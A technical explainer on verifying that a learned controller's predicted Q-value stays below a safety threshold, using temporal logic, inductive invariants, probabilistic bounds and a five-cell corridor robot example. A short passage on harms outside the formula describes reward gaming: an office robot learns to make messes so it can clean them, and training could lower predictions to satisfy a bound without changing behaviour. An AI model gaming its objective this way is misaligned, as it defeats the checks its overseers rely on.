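# Verifying That a Learned Controller's Predicted Q-Value Stays Below a Safety Threshold

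## Q-values, safety thresholds and temporal logic

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to improve that score. Many such controllers include a neural network that predicts how much penalty or danger will follow from an action, a number called the Q-value. Engineers who rely on the Q-value for safety pick a threshold and treat any prediction above it as a warning. They can also seek a mathematical proof that the prediction will never exceed the threshold while the controller runs. How useful such a proof is depends a good deal on what the Q-value represents.

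*Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-jointed robot arm with a depth camera and a network that estimates the risk of a future collision as a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a classical position controller moves the arm, and a learned policy only supplies a starting guess for the controller's calculations. Above 0.8, the learned policy moves the arm directly, away from the obstacle. A month of ordinary work without the estimate passing 0.8 would be encouraging, but an obstacle that would push it higher may not have appeared yet. A proof could establish that the estimate never passes 0.8 during ordinary work, but it might not prove anything about collisions, because the estimate can be wrong.

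### The controller and its Q-value

The usual mathematical model of such a system is the Markov decision process. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) defines it as a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions available in each state, and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Running a policy from the initial state produces a path, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions.

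To this one adds a cost c(s, a) for each step and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks costs that lie further ahead. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted cost to expect if the controller takes that action now and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here E is the average over random outcomes, and c₀, c₁, c₂ are the costs at successive steps. Most of the literature uses Q for reward, so higher is better. From here on, Q measures cost or risk, so lower is safer, and results stated for reward need a change of sign.

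Everything in the sum after the first term is itself a Q-value, one step later and discounted once. That gives the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

Learning algorithms apply the Bellman equation to recorded steps. For each step, they compute the right-hand side from the current estimates and move the left-hand side towards the result. When γ is below 1 and the estimates are stored in a table with one entry per state-action pair, a full round of exact updates shrinks the distance between any two candidate tables to at most γ times its previous value. This makes the update a contraction, so exactly one table satisfies the equation and repeated updates converge to it.

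This argument fails when a neural network replaces the table. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, point out that Q-learning with function approximation has no general guarantee of convergence. It is therefore necessary to distinguish the true Q-value Q^π, which depends on the controller and its environment, from the predicted Q-value Q̂, which the network outputs.

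The superscript π matters too. A Q-value is a forecast for one particular policy. Lee and colleagues trained their arm's risk network on runs of the classical controller, so a reading of 0.9 is roughly a forecast of what happens if that controller carries on. It is no forecast for the learned policy that takes over at 0.8. (Strictly, their network rates a state and not a state together with an action, which makes its output a state value, V^π(s) = Q^π(s, π(s)). For thresholds the difference is minor.)

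### Three quantities that share the letter Q

Papers on safe control use Q for at least three quantities: an expected cost, a probability of failure, and a worst-case margin. "Q is below the threshold" means something different for each.

In a constrained Markov decision process, the most popular formulation of safe reinforcement learning, the controller maximises its reward while keeping its expected discounted cost, the Q-value just defined, at or below a threshold. This limits only the average cost, so it doesn't distinguish a controller that always incurs a cost of 0.1 from one that incurs a cost of 100 once in a thousand runs. Goodall and colleagues make this objection and add that, because future costs are discounted, a policy can lower its expected cost by pushing violations far into the future without ever satisfying a requirement such as "never collide". Geibel and Wysotzki similarly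 object to treating disaster as a large negative reward. In a chemical plant, for example, the return corresponds to the yield, and once the penalty for an explosion is included in the return, nobody can read the probability of an explosion from the total.

Their remedy was to give risk its own Q-function. They mark certain states as error states and end the run when the process enters one. Entering an error state carries a penalty of 1, every other step carries a penalty of 0, and there is no discounting. The total penalty for a run is therefore 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise, so its expected value, which is the Q-value, is the probability of failure. Keeping the Q-value below 0.01 means that, on average, fewer than one run in a hundred ends in an error state.

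The modern version puts the discount back. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a deep network, which they named a safety critic, on the equation

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where I(s) is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. Their controller then samples only actions whose predicted value is at most a threshold ε. The arm's risk network follows the same equation. A failure that lies T steps ahead now contributes γ^T instead of 1, and the effect is not small. With γ = 0.99, a collision that is certain to happen in 23 steps has a value of 0.79, which is under a threshold of 0.8. At the arm's 50 steps per second that is just under half a second away.

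If a run continues with probability γ at every step and otherwise stops for good, the discounted value is the probability that failure comes before the stop. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same random-horizon interpretation for the mirror-image case, in which a system should arrive somewhere safely. With γ = 0.99, this hypothetical run lasts a hundred steps on average, so a bound on the discounted probability only weakly constrains failures much later than that.

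A predicted failure probability may not account for future steps. In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a drone with a network that takes a depth image and a proposed velocity command and returns a probability of collision. When the probability exceeds 0.5, the software adjusts the command until the probability falls below that threshold. But the network is trained to predict collision only at the present step, so a command can pass the test and still lead the drone into a spot it cannot escape.

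With a worst-case margin, the Q-value is the largest value of a function h(s) anywhere on the future path, rather than a sum or an average. The function measures how badly a state breaks the safety rule, and is positive for a violation and zero or negative otherwise. For an arm that must keep 10 centimetres from people, h could be 10 minus the distance in centimetres. *TAIL-Safe (2026)* justifies this approach on the grounds that a single violation spoils the whole run and a sum of rewards can hide one. The natural threshold is 0, since a largest h of at most 0 means that no violation occurs. In the arm example, a threshold of −2 would require a further 2 centimetres of clearance. In *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the system is a humanoid robot, and h is based on the height of its base and the tilt of its body.

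When each action has exactly one outcome, the margin has a Bellman equation as well, with a maximum where the sum used to be:

Q^π(s, a) = max{h(s), Q^π(s′, π(s′))}

The undiscounted equation is not a contraction, and it has spurious solutions. For example, if h never exceeds 5, the constant function Q = 5 satisfies it. Researchers therefore train on a discounted version, in which the right-hand side becomes (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Q^π(s′, π(s′))}. This version has a single solution, which approaches the true margin as γ approaches 1. For any γ below 1, however, the solution's sign can be wrong. If h is −1 for the first k steps of a path and +1 from then on, the discounted value at the start is 2γ^k − 1. With γ = 0.99, this value is negative when the violation is 69 or more steps ahead, so the starting state appears safe. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) accordingly state in *Verifiable Safety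 Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* that a Q-function learned from the discounted equation does not meet their definition of a safety filter, and they check separate conditions after training.

Several papers use the opposite sign convention. In *TAIL-Safe* and *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), higher values are safer and the equations take a minimum. Some papers also reintroduce an average when transitions are random. Rao and colleagues average over the possible next states inside the minimum, while an adversary picks the disturbance. A good value of this kind no longer guarantees that every path avoids a violation.

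### Statements about time

"Never exceeds" is a statement about whole paths, and temporal logic is the standard language for such statements. Its basic units are atomic propositions, which are either true or false in a given state. A labelling function lists the propositions that hold in each state, and replacing every state on a path with its list gives a trace. Goodall and colleagues use a small Pac-Man game with two propositions: "ghost" holds when the ghost and Pac-Man share a square, and "food" holds when Pac-Man picks up the food.

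Three operators are used most often. G p ("always p") holds on a trace when p is true now and at every later position. F p ("eventually p") holds when p is true now or at some later position. p U q ("p until q") holds when q is true at some position and p is true at every position before it. The task in the game is then G(not ghost) and F(food). On a trace that alternates forever between {a} and {a, b}, G a holds, G b fails and F b holds. On a trace that begins {a}, then the empty list, then {b}, a U b fails because a is false at the second position, before b is true. Once the policy has fixed the action, "the predicted Q-value is at most τ" is also true or false in each state, so G can be applied to it like any other proposition.

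The common temporal logics differ in how they treat the paths a system may take. A linear temporal logic (LTL) formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula when all its paths do. A computation tree logic (CTL) formula can require, at any state, that something holds on all paths from there or on at least one. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces "all" and "at least one" with a probability bound, as in "with probability at least 0.99, no collision ever happens".

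Randour, in *Computation tree logic*, gives "wherever the system goes, it could still get back to b" as an example of a property that CTL can express but LTL cannot, because it refers to paths that the system could take but never does. A plain "always" property doesn't refer to such paths, and it means the same in LTL and CTL. PCTL becomes relevant when the environment is random. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) write in *Probabilistic Model Checking* that PCTL was proposed for both Markov decision processes and Markov chains. A Markov decision process becomes a Markov chain once a policy makes all the choices. For an "always" property on a chain with finitely many states, "on every path" and "with probability 1" are equivalent, because a path that breaks the property does so after finitely many steps, and any finite path that can occur has positive probability.

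### Testing, proving, and what a verifier can conclude

No finite number of good runs can confirm an "always" statement, because a single bad state in a later run would refute it. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) argue in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that formal verification is needed because trials alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions or after a long chain of small errors. A proof has to cover every case in its stated range, including those that nobody thought to test.

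Marzari and colleagues describe two ways for a program to produce such a proof about a neural network. The first is to search the entire input range for a counterexample, an input that produces a forbidden output. If the search finds none, the property holds. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network. The second is to pass the whole range through the network and compute an outer estimate of the possible outputs, which may be too wide but never too narrow. Suppose the true maximum of a risk network over some range is 0.75, but the estimate is 0.83. If the threshold is 0.8, the program can't tell from this estimate whether the property holds. It can then split the range into smaller pieces, where the estimates are tighter, and try again.

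A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved really holds. It is complete if it can prove every property that holds, given enough time. Neither property alone guarantees a useful verifier, since a program that always answers "don't know" is sound and one that always answers "proved" is complete. The outer-estimate method without splitting is sound but incomplete. In the survey's classification, the solver-based tool Marabou is both sound and complete, while NNV 2.0, which uses outer estimates, is sound only. A safety claim requires soundness because an unsound verifier may pass an unsafe controller. An incomplete verifier wastes effort on safe controllers that it can't prove safe.

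A "proved" result from a sound verifier guarantees only the statement the verifier was given. If that statement is "for every input in this range, Q̂ is at most 0.8", a camera could still deliver inputs outside the range, and Q̂ could still be far from Q^π.

A verification method can also be incomplete by design. Li and colleagues check, among other conditions, that whenever a state and action have a Q-value of at most 0, some action in the next state also has a Q-value of at most 0. Searching over all next actions would take a lot of computation, so they train a second network to propose one action and check whether its Q-value is at most 0. If the check succeeds, a suitable action exists and the conclusion is sound. The check can fail even when the condition is true, because a different action might have worked.

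## How the bound is written as a temporal-logic formula

The requirement that "the predicted Q-value stays below the threshold" is too ambiguous for a verifier to check. It could apply to the action the controller picks or to every available action, and to all states or only the reachable ones. No published work seems to focus mainly on this requirement, but temporal logic has a standard way to express each reading.

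### Turning the prediction into a proposition

The comparison Q̂(s, a) ≤ τ is true or false for each pair of state and action, which is the form that atomic propositions take in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026). Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, attach labels to states alone, which is the more common arrangement. The policy then has to supply the action:

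p is true in s if and only if Q̂(s, π(s)) ≤ τ

To label a state s, one runs the policy on it, passes s and the chosen action to the Q-network, and marks p as true if the output is at most τ. The requirement that p hold at every step is written G p, or in full G(Q̂(s, π(s)) ≤ τ). If the policy is stochastic, π(s) is not a single action, so one can either require the bound for every action the policy might pick in s or include the sampled action in the state.

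G p is true or false of a path, so the requirement must also specify where paths start. In Marzari and colleagues' definition of the problem, the verifier takes a set of initial states, the policy, and the formula as input. A single path that starts in that set and breaks the formula violates the requirement.

### A robot in a corridor

In this example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a pit that the robot can't leave, and cell 4 has a charger, where the robot stays. The policy moves the robot right from cells 2 and 3, but a fault makes it move the robot left from cell 1. Q̂ is the predicted probability of ending up in the pit, and the threshold τ is 0.05.

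| Cell | Next cell | Q̂ | p | G p from this cell | Smallest τ − Q̂ on the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pit) | 0 | 1.00 | false | fails | −0.95 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | true | fails | −0.95 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | true | holds | 0.02 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.02 | true | holds | 0.03 |
| 4 (charger) | 4 | 0.01 | true | holds | 0.04 |

From cell 2 the robot visits cells 3 and 4 and stays there. The predictions along the way are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, so G p holds. From cell 1 the robot drops into the pit on its first move, so p is true at the start but false from the second position on, and G p fails.

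The prediction for cell 1 is badly wrong, because a robot there is certain to fall into the pit. G p is false from cell 1 only because the prediction for the pit itself is high. An alarm that went off whenever p was false would not go off until the robot had fallen in.

### Which actions and which states

The proposition p requires Q̂(s, a) ≤ τ for the action a that the controller picks in state s. A stricter version requires this for every available action, and a looser version requires it for at least one. In any state, the stricter version implies p, and p implies the looser version. If the policy always picks the action with the lowest predicted Q-value, p and the looser version are equivalent.

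The strict version is often too demanding. A robot beside a drop nearly always has some action that would take it over the edge, but that doesn't make its controller unsafe if the controller never picks that action. The strict version makes sense when a person or another program may override the controller for one step, because Q^π(s, a) is the forecast for taking action a now and following the policy π afterwards.

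Although the loose version doesn't restrict what the controller does, it suits a system with a safety filter, which replaces any action whose predicted Q-value is too high. A controller that samples only actions within the threshold, like that of Srinivasan and colleagues, satisfies p by construction in every state that has such an action. Verification must still show that the controller never reaches a state without one.

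The choice of states matters as much. The bound Q̂(s, π(s)) ≤ τ can be required for every state in some region, such as all positions within a metre of the start. This is an open-loop property, which concerns the network's output for given inputs and can be checked without a model of how the system moves. Marzari and colleagues call such checks step-wise and contrast them with multi-step checks, which follow the controller and its environment over time. G p belongs with the multi-step checks and covers all reachable states and no others.

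In the corridor, neither result implies the other. The bound holds in cells 1 to 4, but G p fails from cell 1 because the path leads to cell 5, where the bound fails. G p holds from cell 2 because the robot never reaches cell 5, even though the bound fails over the region of all five cells. A proof over a region establishes G p only if the region contains every reachable state, which must be shown separately by analyzing how the system moves.

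### Invariants and induction

Course notes from the University of Washington define an invariant as a set of states that contains every reachable state. G p therefore means that the states where p is true form an invariant. In a five-cell corridor, one can list the reachable states and check that p is true in each. When the state consists of real numbers, such as joint angles and speeds, one cannot list the reachable states, so the usual method is induction.

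An inductive proof has two steps. The first, initiation, shows that the property holds in every initial state. The second, consecution, shows that wherever the property holds, it still holds after one more step. Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an example of a true property for which consecution fails. A program starts with x = 1 and y = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x, using the old x. The value of y never drops below 1. But consecution must also cover the state x = −1 and y = 1, which the program never reaches, because it satisfies "y is at least 1". One step after that state, y is 0.

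Bradley calls such a state a counterexample to induction. The remedy is to strengthen the property until it excludes the state. Here "x is at least 0" is inductive by itself, and once it is established, consecution for "y is at least 1" succeeds.

The corridor has the same problem when the robot starts in cell 2. Initiation succeeds because p is true there. Consecution fails because p is also true in cell 1, and from cell 1 the robot moves to the pit, where p is false. So p is an invariant but not an inductive invariant, and cell 1 is the counterexample to induction. Adding the condition "position at least 2" to p leaves cells 2, 3 and 4, and from these the robot moves to cells 3, 4 and 4, which are all in the set. The combined property is therefore inductive, and it proves G p from cell 2.

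A failed consecution check is therefore weak evidence against a bound. *Incremental, Inductive Model Checking* (Bradley, 2013) states that such a failure does not imply that the property is false. The extra condition can also be harder to find than it was here. If the program instead replaces x with x + y and y with y + x, neither "x is at least 0" nor "y is at least 1" is inductive alone, but the two together are. Bounds on Q̂ will often need such extra conditions, since there is no particular reason for the set where a learned network's output is low to be closed under the system's transitions.

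For a finite system, a program can find the extra condition automatically. In computation tree logic the requirement is AG p, "on all paths, always p". The documentation of NuSMV, a model checker, describes AG p as a greatest fixed point, which a program can compute by elimination. It starts with all the states, and in each round keeps only those where p is true and every successor was kept in the previous round. In the corridor, the first round removes cell 0, the second removes cell 1 and the third removes nothing. The remaining cells, 2, 3 and 4, are exactly those from which G p holds, so the extra condition is "position at least 2". NuSMV's documentation notes that this method can be quite inefficient. If the reachable states are already known, the program only needs to test whether p is true in all of them.

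Another option is k-induction, which assumes the property for k consecutive states in the consecution step and proves it for the next one. With k = 2, the corridor needs no extra condition. The only move that breaks p is from cell 1 to the pit, and no cell leads to cell 1, so a state with p false never directly follows two consecutive states with p true. Bradley warns that the necessary k is sometimes small but can be prohibitively large.

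### Allowing for chance

In a random environment, AG p can be too strict. Suppose the robot's wheels sometimes slip in cell 2, so that with probability 0.005 it rolls left into cell 1 and from there into the pit. AG p is then false from cell 2, because one possible path breaks the bound. The formula P≥0.99[G p], in probabilistic computation tree logic, is still true, because the bound holds throughout a run with probability 0.995. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* describes the probability operator of this logic as a limit on the chance of reaching a given set of states, so P≥0.99[G p] means that the chance of ever reaching a state where p is false is at most 0.01.

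The two probabilities, 0.05 and 0.99, can be changed independently. The threshold τ = 0.05 applies to the network's predictions about the pit. The 0.99 applies to how often those predictions stay within the threshold for a whole run, which depends on the real transition probabilities.

A "whole run" may also be very long. If a patrolling robot never docks and each step has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a prediction above τ, the bound holds for 1,000 steps with probability 0.99, but the probability that it holds over an endless run is zero. The formula for such a system needs a time limit. The model checker PRISM allows one on "eventually", so a user can require that the probability of p becoming false within 1,000 steps is at most 0.01.

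The result also depends on the starting state and on any choices the model leaves open. When a model has several initial states, PRISM returns "true" for a probability bound only if the bound holds from all of them. The corridor therefore fails the bound if cells 1 and 2 are both initial states. If the model leaves a choice open, such as whether a person steps into the corridor, G p has no single probability, but PRISM can compute its minimum and maximum. For a guarantee, the minimum is the value to compare with 0.99.

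### Measuring how close the prediction comes

G p gives the same answer for a path whose predictions peak at 0.049 and one whose predictions peak at 0.001. Signal temporal logic, which deals with numerical signals, replaces the yes or no with a number called robustness. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, use the same idea in a related logic for robots. There, a condition of the form f(s) < c has robustness c − f(s), and "always" takes the minimum over all steps. Substituting the predicted Q-value for f and the threshold for c gives

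ρ = min over t of [τ − Q̂(s_t, π(s_t))]

The last column of the corridor table gives the robustness. From cell 2 it is 0.02, so G p would still hold if every prediction on the path rose by 0.02. From cell 1 it is −0.95, so G p fails. A robustness of 0 means that the highest prediction on the path equals the threshold, and G p still holds because p allows equality. Li, Vasile and Belta use a strict inequality, so in their logic the sign of the robustness shows whether a formula holds only when the robustness isn't 0.

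Robustness has the same units as the prediction, but it gets harder to interpret when a formula combines several quantities. In *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020) balanced a pole on a simulated cart under the rule that the cart always stays within 0.1 of the centre and the pole always within 12 degrees of vertical. Even a still cart at the centre with an upright pole has a robustness of only 0.1, because robustness is the smaller of the two margins, which here is the one for position. Similarly, if a formula combined Q̂ ≤ 0.05 with a speed limit, the Q-value would usually determine the robustness simply because its scale is small.

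A simple monitor can track the robustness during operation. The monitors that Adalat and Belardinelli build for "always" store the lowest value so far and update it at each step. Their logic uses values between 0 and 1, so τ − Q̂ would need rescaling. It also works on finite runs, so a positive result covers only the steps already taken. Because a violation is final, their monitors for safety formulas give a fixed penalty (or zero reward) for the rest of the run once one occurs.

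Li, Vasile and Belta maximise robustness when they train or plan, as do Kapoor and colleagues. This is reasonable for physical quantities such as positions and angles, but riskier for a predicted Q-value. If the training process can also adjust the Q-network, it can raise the robustness by lowering the predictions, without changing what the robot does.

### When the value already contains the "always"

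So far Q̂ has been an arbitrary number that a network assigns to each state and action. A Q-value that represents a worst-case margin is more closely linked to temporal logic. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) works out this link in detail. For any temporal-logic formula φ, it defines a value V*[φ](x), the best robustness that any sequence of actions can achieve from state x. In the paper's convention, higher values are better.

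For the basic operators, these values were already familiar from control theory. The value of G q measures how well a system can avoid an obstacle, the value of F r measures how well it can reach a target, and the value of q U r measures how well it can avoid the obstacle until it reaches the target. Suppose the sign is reversed so that lower is safer, and h is positive in a violation. Then the value of "always h ≤ 0" is the worst-case margin under the best possible controller, which is the smallest achievable maximum of h along the future path.

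The new result concerns more complicated formulas, which have no obvious Bellman equation. One example is F G q, which means "eventually reach the safe zone and stay there for good". Sharpless and colleagues first solve for the value of G q, which shows from which states the robot can stay in the zone. They then treat "the value of G q is at least 0" as a new atomic proposition and solve the simpler problem of reaching a state where it is true. They prove that this gives the right value for the whole formula. The proposition p is likewise a thresholded value used inside a larger formula.

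"And" is harder to handle. On any one path, the robustness of "reach r and always q" is the smaller of the two parts' robustness scores. But the value of the combination can be lower than the smaller of the two parts' values, because the best action sequence for one part may not suit the other. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of a canoeist who wants to cross a river without hitting rocks. If rocks block the whole width, the canoeist can cross, and can also avoid every rock by staying put, but can't do both. They get around this problem by rewriting many such formulas as a single "until", but for N targets in any order, the method needs 2^N − 1 values.

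A learning algorithm built on these rules reliably handled sequences of up to 128 targets in a fixed order in simulation. It also ran on a team of small drones and a four-legged robot. The theorems assume that each action has exactly one outcome. With random outcomes and averages, the equalities become inequalities.

For a worst-case margin, the outer G in G(Q ≤ τ) is redundant if the policy is fixed, outcomes are deterministic, and Q^π is exact and undiscounted. In that case, Q^π(s_t, π(s_t)) is the largest h from step t onwards. The maximum at the next step leaves out s_t, so it can't be higher. Checking Q^π ≤ τ in the initial state is therefore equivalent to checking G(Q^π ≤ τ), and both are equivalent to checking G(h ≤ τ). This is an instance of the law that G G q is equivalent to G q.

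The set where Q^π ≤ τ is then inductive too. If h is 1 in the corridor's pit and −1 elsewhere, the exact values for cells 0 to 4 are 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1. With τ = 0, cells 2, 3 and 4 pass, the same cells that remained after the elimination above.

The argument depends on each of its assumptions, and without them the G does real work:

- A learned Q̂ can rise along a path, as it does from 0.04 to 1.00 when the robot leaves cell 1.
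- A discounted margin can start below 0 and cross it as a violation comes nearer, so a check at the start can miss what a check at every step would catch.
- A failure probability can rise because chance goes the wrong way. With an exact value of 0.05 at the start, one run in twenty fails, and in each of those runs the value reaches 1.

V* describes the best controller rather than the one driving the robot. The best controller would move right from cell 1, so V* is safe there even though the robot is about to fall. Sharpless and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* that requiring a good value at every step removes this mismatch for formulas without "until", which include G q. They use the result to build a filter that works with any controller. It allows the controller's action if the action's value is good, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the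 best value.

The same paper shows that the result doesn't extend to goals. Suppose a robot can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at any time, and its task is "eventually reach 1". Since 1 is always one step away, every action has the best possible value at every step, even if the robot stays in 0 forever and never completes the task. A deadline on the goal removes this problem, but without one, a Q-value that stays good is no evidence that the robot will ever reach the charger. In So and colleagues' grid-world test, a filter that enforced only the safety part of a task kept two agents safe, but they blocked each other and never finished.

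### Harms outside the formula

If only the prediction for the pit is changed, to 0.03, the robot still drops into the pit on its first move from cell 1, but the predictions along its path are now 0.04, 0.03, 0.03 and so on. G p therefore holds with a robustness of 0.01, even though the robot is in the pit. Trying to prove G p by induction doesn't expose the problem, because p is now true in all five cells, which makes it trivially inductive and the proof correct.

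With the original numbers, any path into the pit violated G p because the predicted value at the pit was above τ. More generally, G p rules out failure if Q̂ is above τ in every failure state. One can check that condition separately or add the failure label to the formula. For example, G(p and not pit) fails from cell 1 with either set of numbers.

This remedy works only for harms that someone has labelled. Suppose a power cable runs across cell 3, and the robot damages it on every trip to the charger. If only the pit counts as a failure, the true Q-value from cell 2 is 0, and a perfect network would predict 0. G p then holds even though the robot damages the cable.

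Li, Vasile and Belta repeat a well-known example of the same problem in a reward signal. An office robot rewarded for each mess it cleans up may learn to make messes first. The signal includes no penalty for making a mess, so no Q-value based on it would reflect the harm, however accurate the network or strict the threshold. In response, both they and Kapoor and colleagues write the specification directly in terms of distances, positions and angles. A formula about Q̂ depends on the cost signal instead, so it leaves out anything that signal leaves out. Adding "not cable" would make the corridor's formula fail from cell 2 after a single move, but only someone who already knew about the cable would add it.

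## What a bound guarantees when the Q-value is exact

If the network's predicted Q-value always equals the true one, the formula "always, Q is at most τ" describes the controller's real chance of failure. Depending on how Q is defined, the formula can mean that failure is impossible, or it can hold even for a controller that is certain to fail. Real networks make errors, which weakens all the guarantees in this section.

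### Risk without a discount

Without discounting, Q^π is the probability of failure, and it equals 1 in a failure state. So if the formula covers failure states, a proof that it holds on all paths rules out failure for any τ below 1. A proof with τ = 0.99 guarantees as much as one with τ = 0.01, because either way the true risk is 0 in every reachable state.

In practice the formula may leave out failure states. Srinivasan and colleagues end a run as soon as it fails, and so does *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). The policy therefore never picks an action in a failure state, so there is no Q-value to compare with τ. The formula then requires Q^π ≤ τ only in the states that the controller reaches before failing, and from each of those it may still fail with probability up to τ.

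Suppose the wheel slip in cell 2 of the corridor sends the robot straight into the pit. With τ = 0.05 and the pit left out, the bound holds from cell 2, even though one run in 200 ends in the pit. If the slip only takes the robot to cell 1, as before, the bound fails because the true Q-value in cell 1 is 1. So the bound rules out positions where the robot is intact but will probably end up in the pit, but it doesn't rule out sudden accidents.

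The limit τ also applies to a single run, so at 1% per run, a thousand runs will produce up to ten failures on average. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) reports some failures even with a threshold of 0. It attributes most of them to network error early in training, but adds that bounding the probability of failure still leaves some failures.

An exact probability can also average over facts that the controller doesn't know. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) defines the Q-value on the physical state together with the controller's current beliefs about its task. If one floor in a hundred is icy and the robot always falls on ice, the exact Q-value before the first step is 0.01, even on an icy floor. Once the robot recognises the ice, the Q-value rises to 1 and the bound fails, but if the robot falls first, the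 bound holds until the fall.

### The horizon formula

With a discount, the Q-value is E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps to failure and γ^T counts as 0 if the controller never fails. (If the formula covers failure states, discounting changes nothing, because Q is still 1 there.) Every run that fails within H steps contributes at least γ^H to the average. Hence Q is at least γ^H times the probability of such a run, and

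P(T ≤ H) ≤ Q / γ^H

The limit loosens quickly as H grows. With γ = 0.99 and Q at most 0.01, it is:

| Steps H | γ^H | Highest possible chance of failure by step H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 0.134 | 7.5% |
| 400 | 0.018 | 56% |
| 458 | 0.010 | 99.8% |

The formula gives no information beyond 458 steps, which is about nine seconds at the robot arm's 50 steps per second. Raising γ to 0.999 extends the limit to about 4,600 steps, or a minute and a half.

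*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) proves the same relation in a different form, using a constraint on the discounted time that a system spends in its safe set. Its theorem can be rearranged to show that if the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most δγ^H, the probability of failure up to step H is at most δ. A guarantee over many steps therefore requires a very small threshold. To limit the failure probability to 1% over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, the threshold would be about 0.0000004.

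### A small hazard at every step

Now consider a delivery robot whose axle breaks with probability 0.0001 at each step, whatever the robot does. Its Q-value is the same in every state before the break, so the Bellman equation becomes

Q = γ[0.0001 + 0.9999 Q]

With γ = 0.99 the solution is about 0.0098, so the robot meets a threshold of 0.01 at every step until the axle breaks. The axle has a 63% chance of breaking within 10,000 steps and is certain to break eventually. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of safety conditions that cover only a short time ahead, because a system can satisfy them with high probability at each moment while the risk accumulates.

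The horizon formula uses only one Q-value, the one at the start. The "always" in the requirement gives somewhat more. In any state before failure, the Bellman equation makes the expected next Q-value equal to Q/γ, so Q rises on average by Q(1 − γ)/γ, which is at most τ(1 − γ)/γ. Count Q as 1 from the moment of failure onwards. After H steps its average is then at most τ plus H such rises, and the chance of having failed can't be higher than that average:

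P(T ≤ H) ≤ τ[1 + H(1 − γ)/γ]

With γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, this bound limits the chance of failure to 2.0% within 100 steps and 11% within 1,000. The limit reaches 100% only at 9,801 steps.

The same argument shows that the average time to failure is at least 9,801 steps, or a little over three minutes at 50 steps per second. This is the best possible bound, because a robot with a constant hazard of 1 in 9,801 per step has a Q-value of exactly 0.01. From a single Q-value of 0.01, a lemma in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an average of at least 458 steps, once its rewards are converted to risk.

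A bound guarantees much more when each action has exactly one outcome. A failure N steps ahead then has a value of exactly γ^N, which rises at every step and reaches γ just before the failure. With γ = 0.99, keeping the Q-value below any threshold under 0.99 at every step therefore rules out failure, even if the formula leaves out failure states. As with a discounted margin, checking only the start isn't enough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* proves the counterpart for safe arrival in such a system, where the discounted value is above 0 exactly when the controller eventually arrives safely. In a random system, only a threshold of 0 gives a guarantee for all time.

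### Filters and accumulated gambles

These results assume that the Q-value is for the policy that is running. A safety filter may break that assumption. In *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a task policy proposes actions and a backup policy takes over when a proposal is too risky. The filter uses the probability of failure if the agent takes the proposed action once and then follows the backup policy. Even when exact, that probability can be a poor measure of the risk from an agent that keeps proposing risky actions.

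Suppose a courier robot can save time by crossing a road, with a 1% chance of being hit. The backup policy stays on the pavement and never fails, so its Q-value for crossing is 0.01 each time. A filter with a threshold of 0.01 allows every crossing. After 100 crossings, the probability that the robot has been hit is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Goodall and Belardinelli's remedy is a risk budget. They replace the fixed threshold with a sequence ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … whose sum is at most ε, the total risk allowed for the run. By their theorem, the agent then fails with probability at most ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. The sum comes from how the backup policy's risk changes at each step. When the backup policy acts, this risk stays the same on average. When the agent's own action passes the filter at step t, the average risk after the step is at most ε_t, so it rises by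 at most ε_t. The chance of failure is therefore at most the backup policy's initial risk plus the sum of the thresholds.

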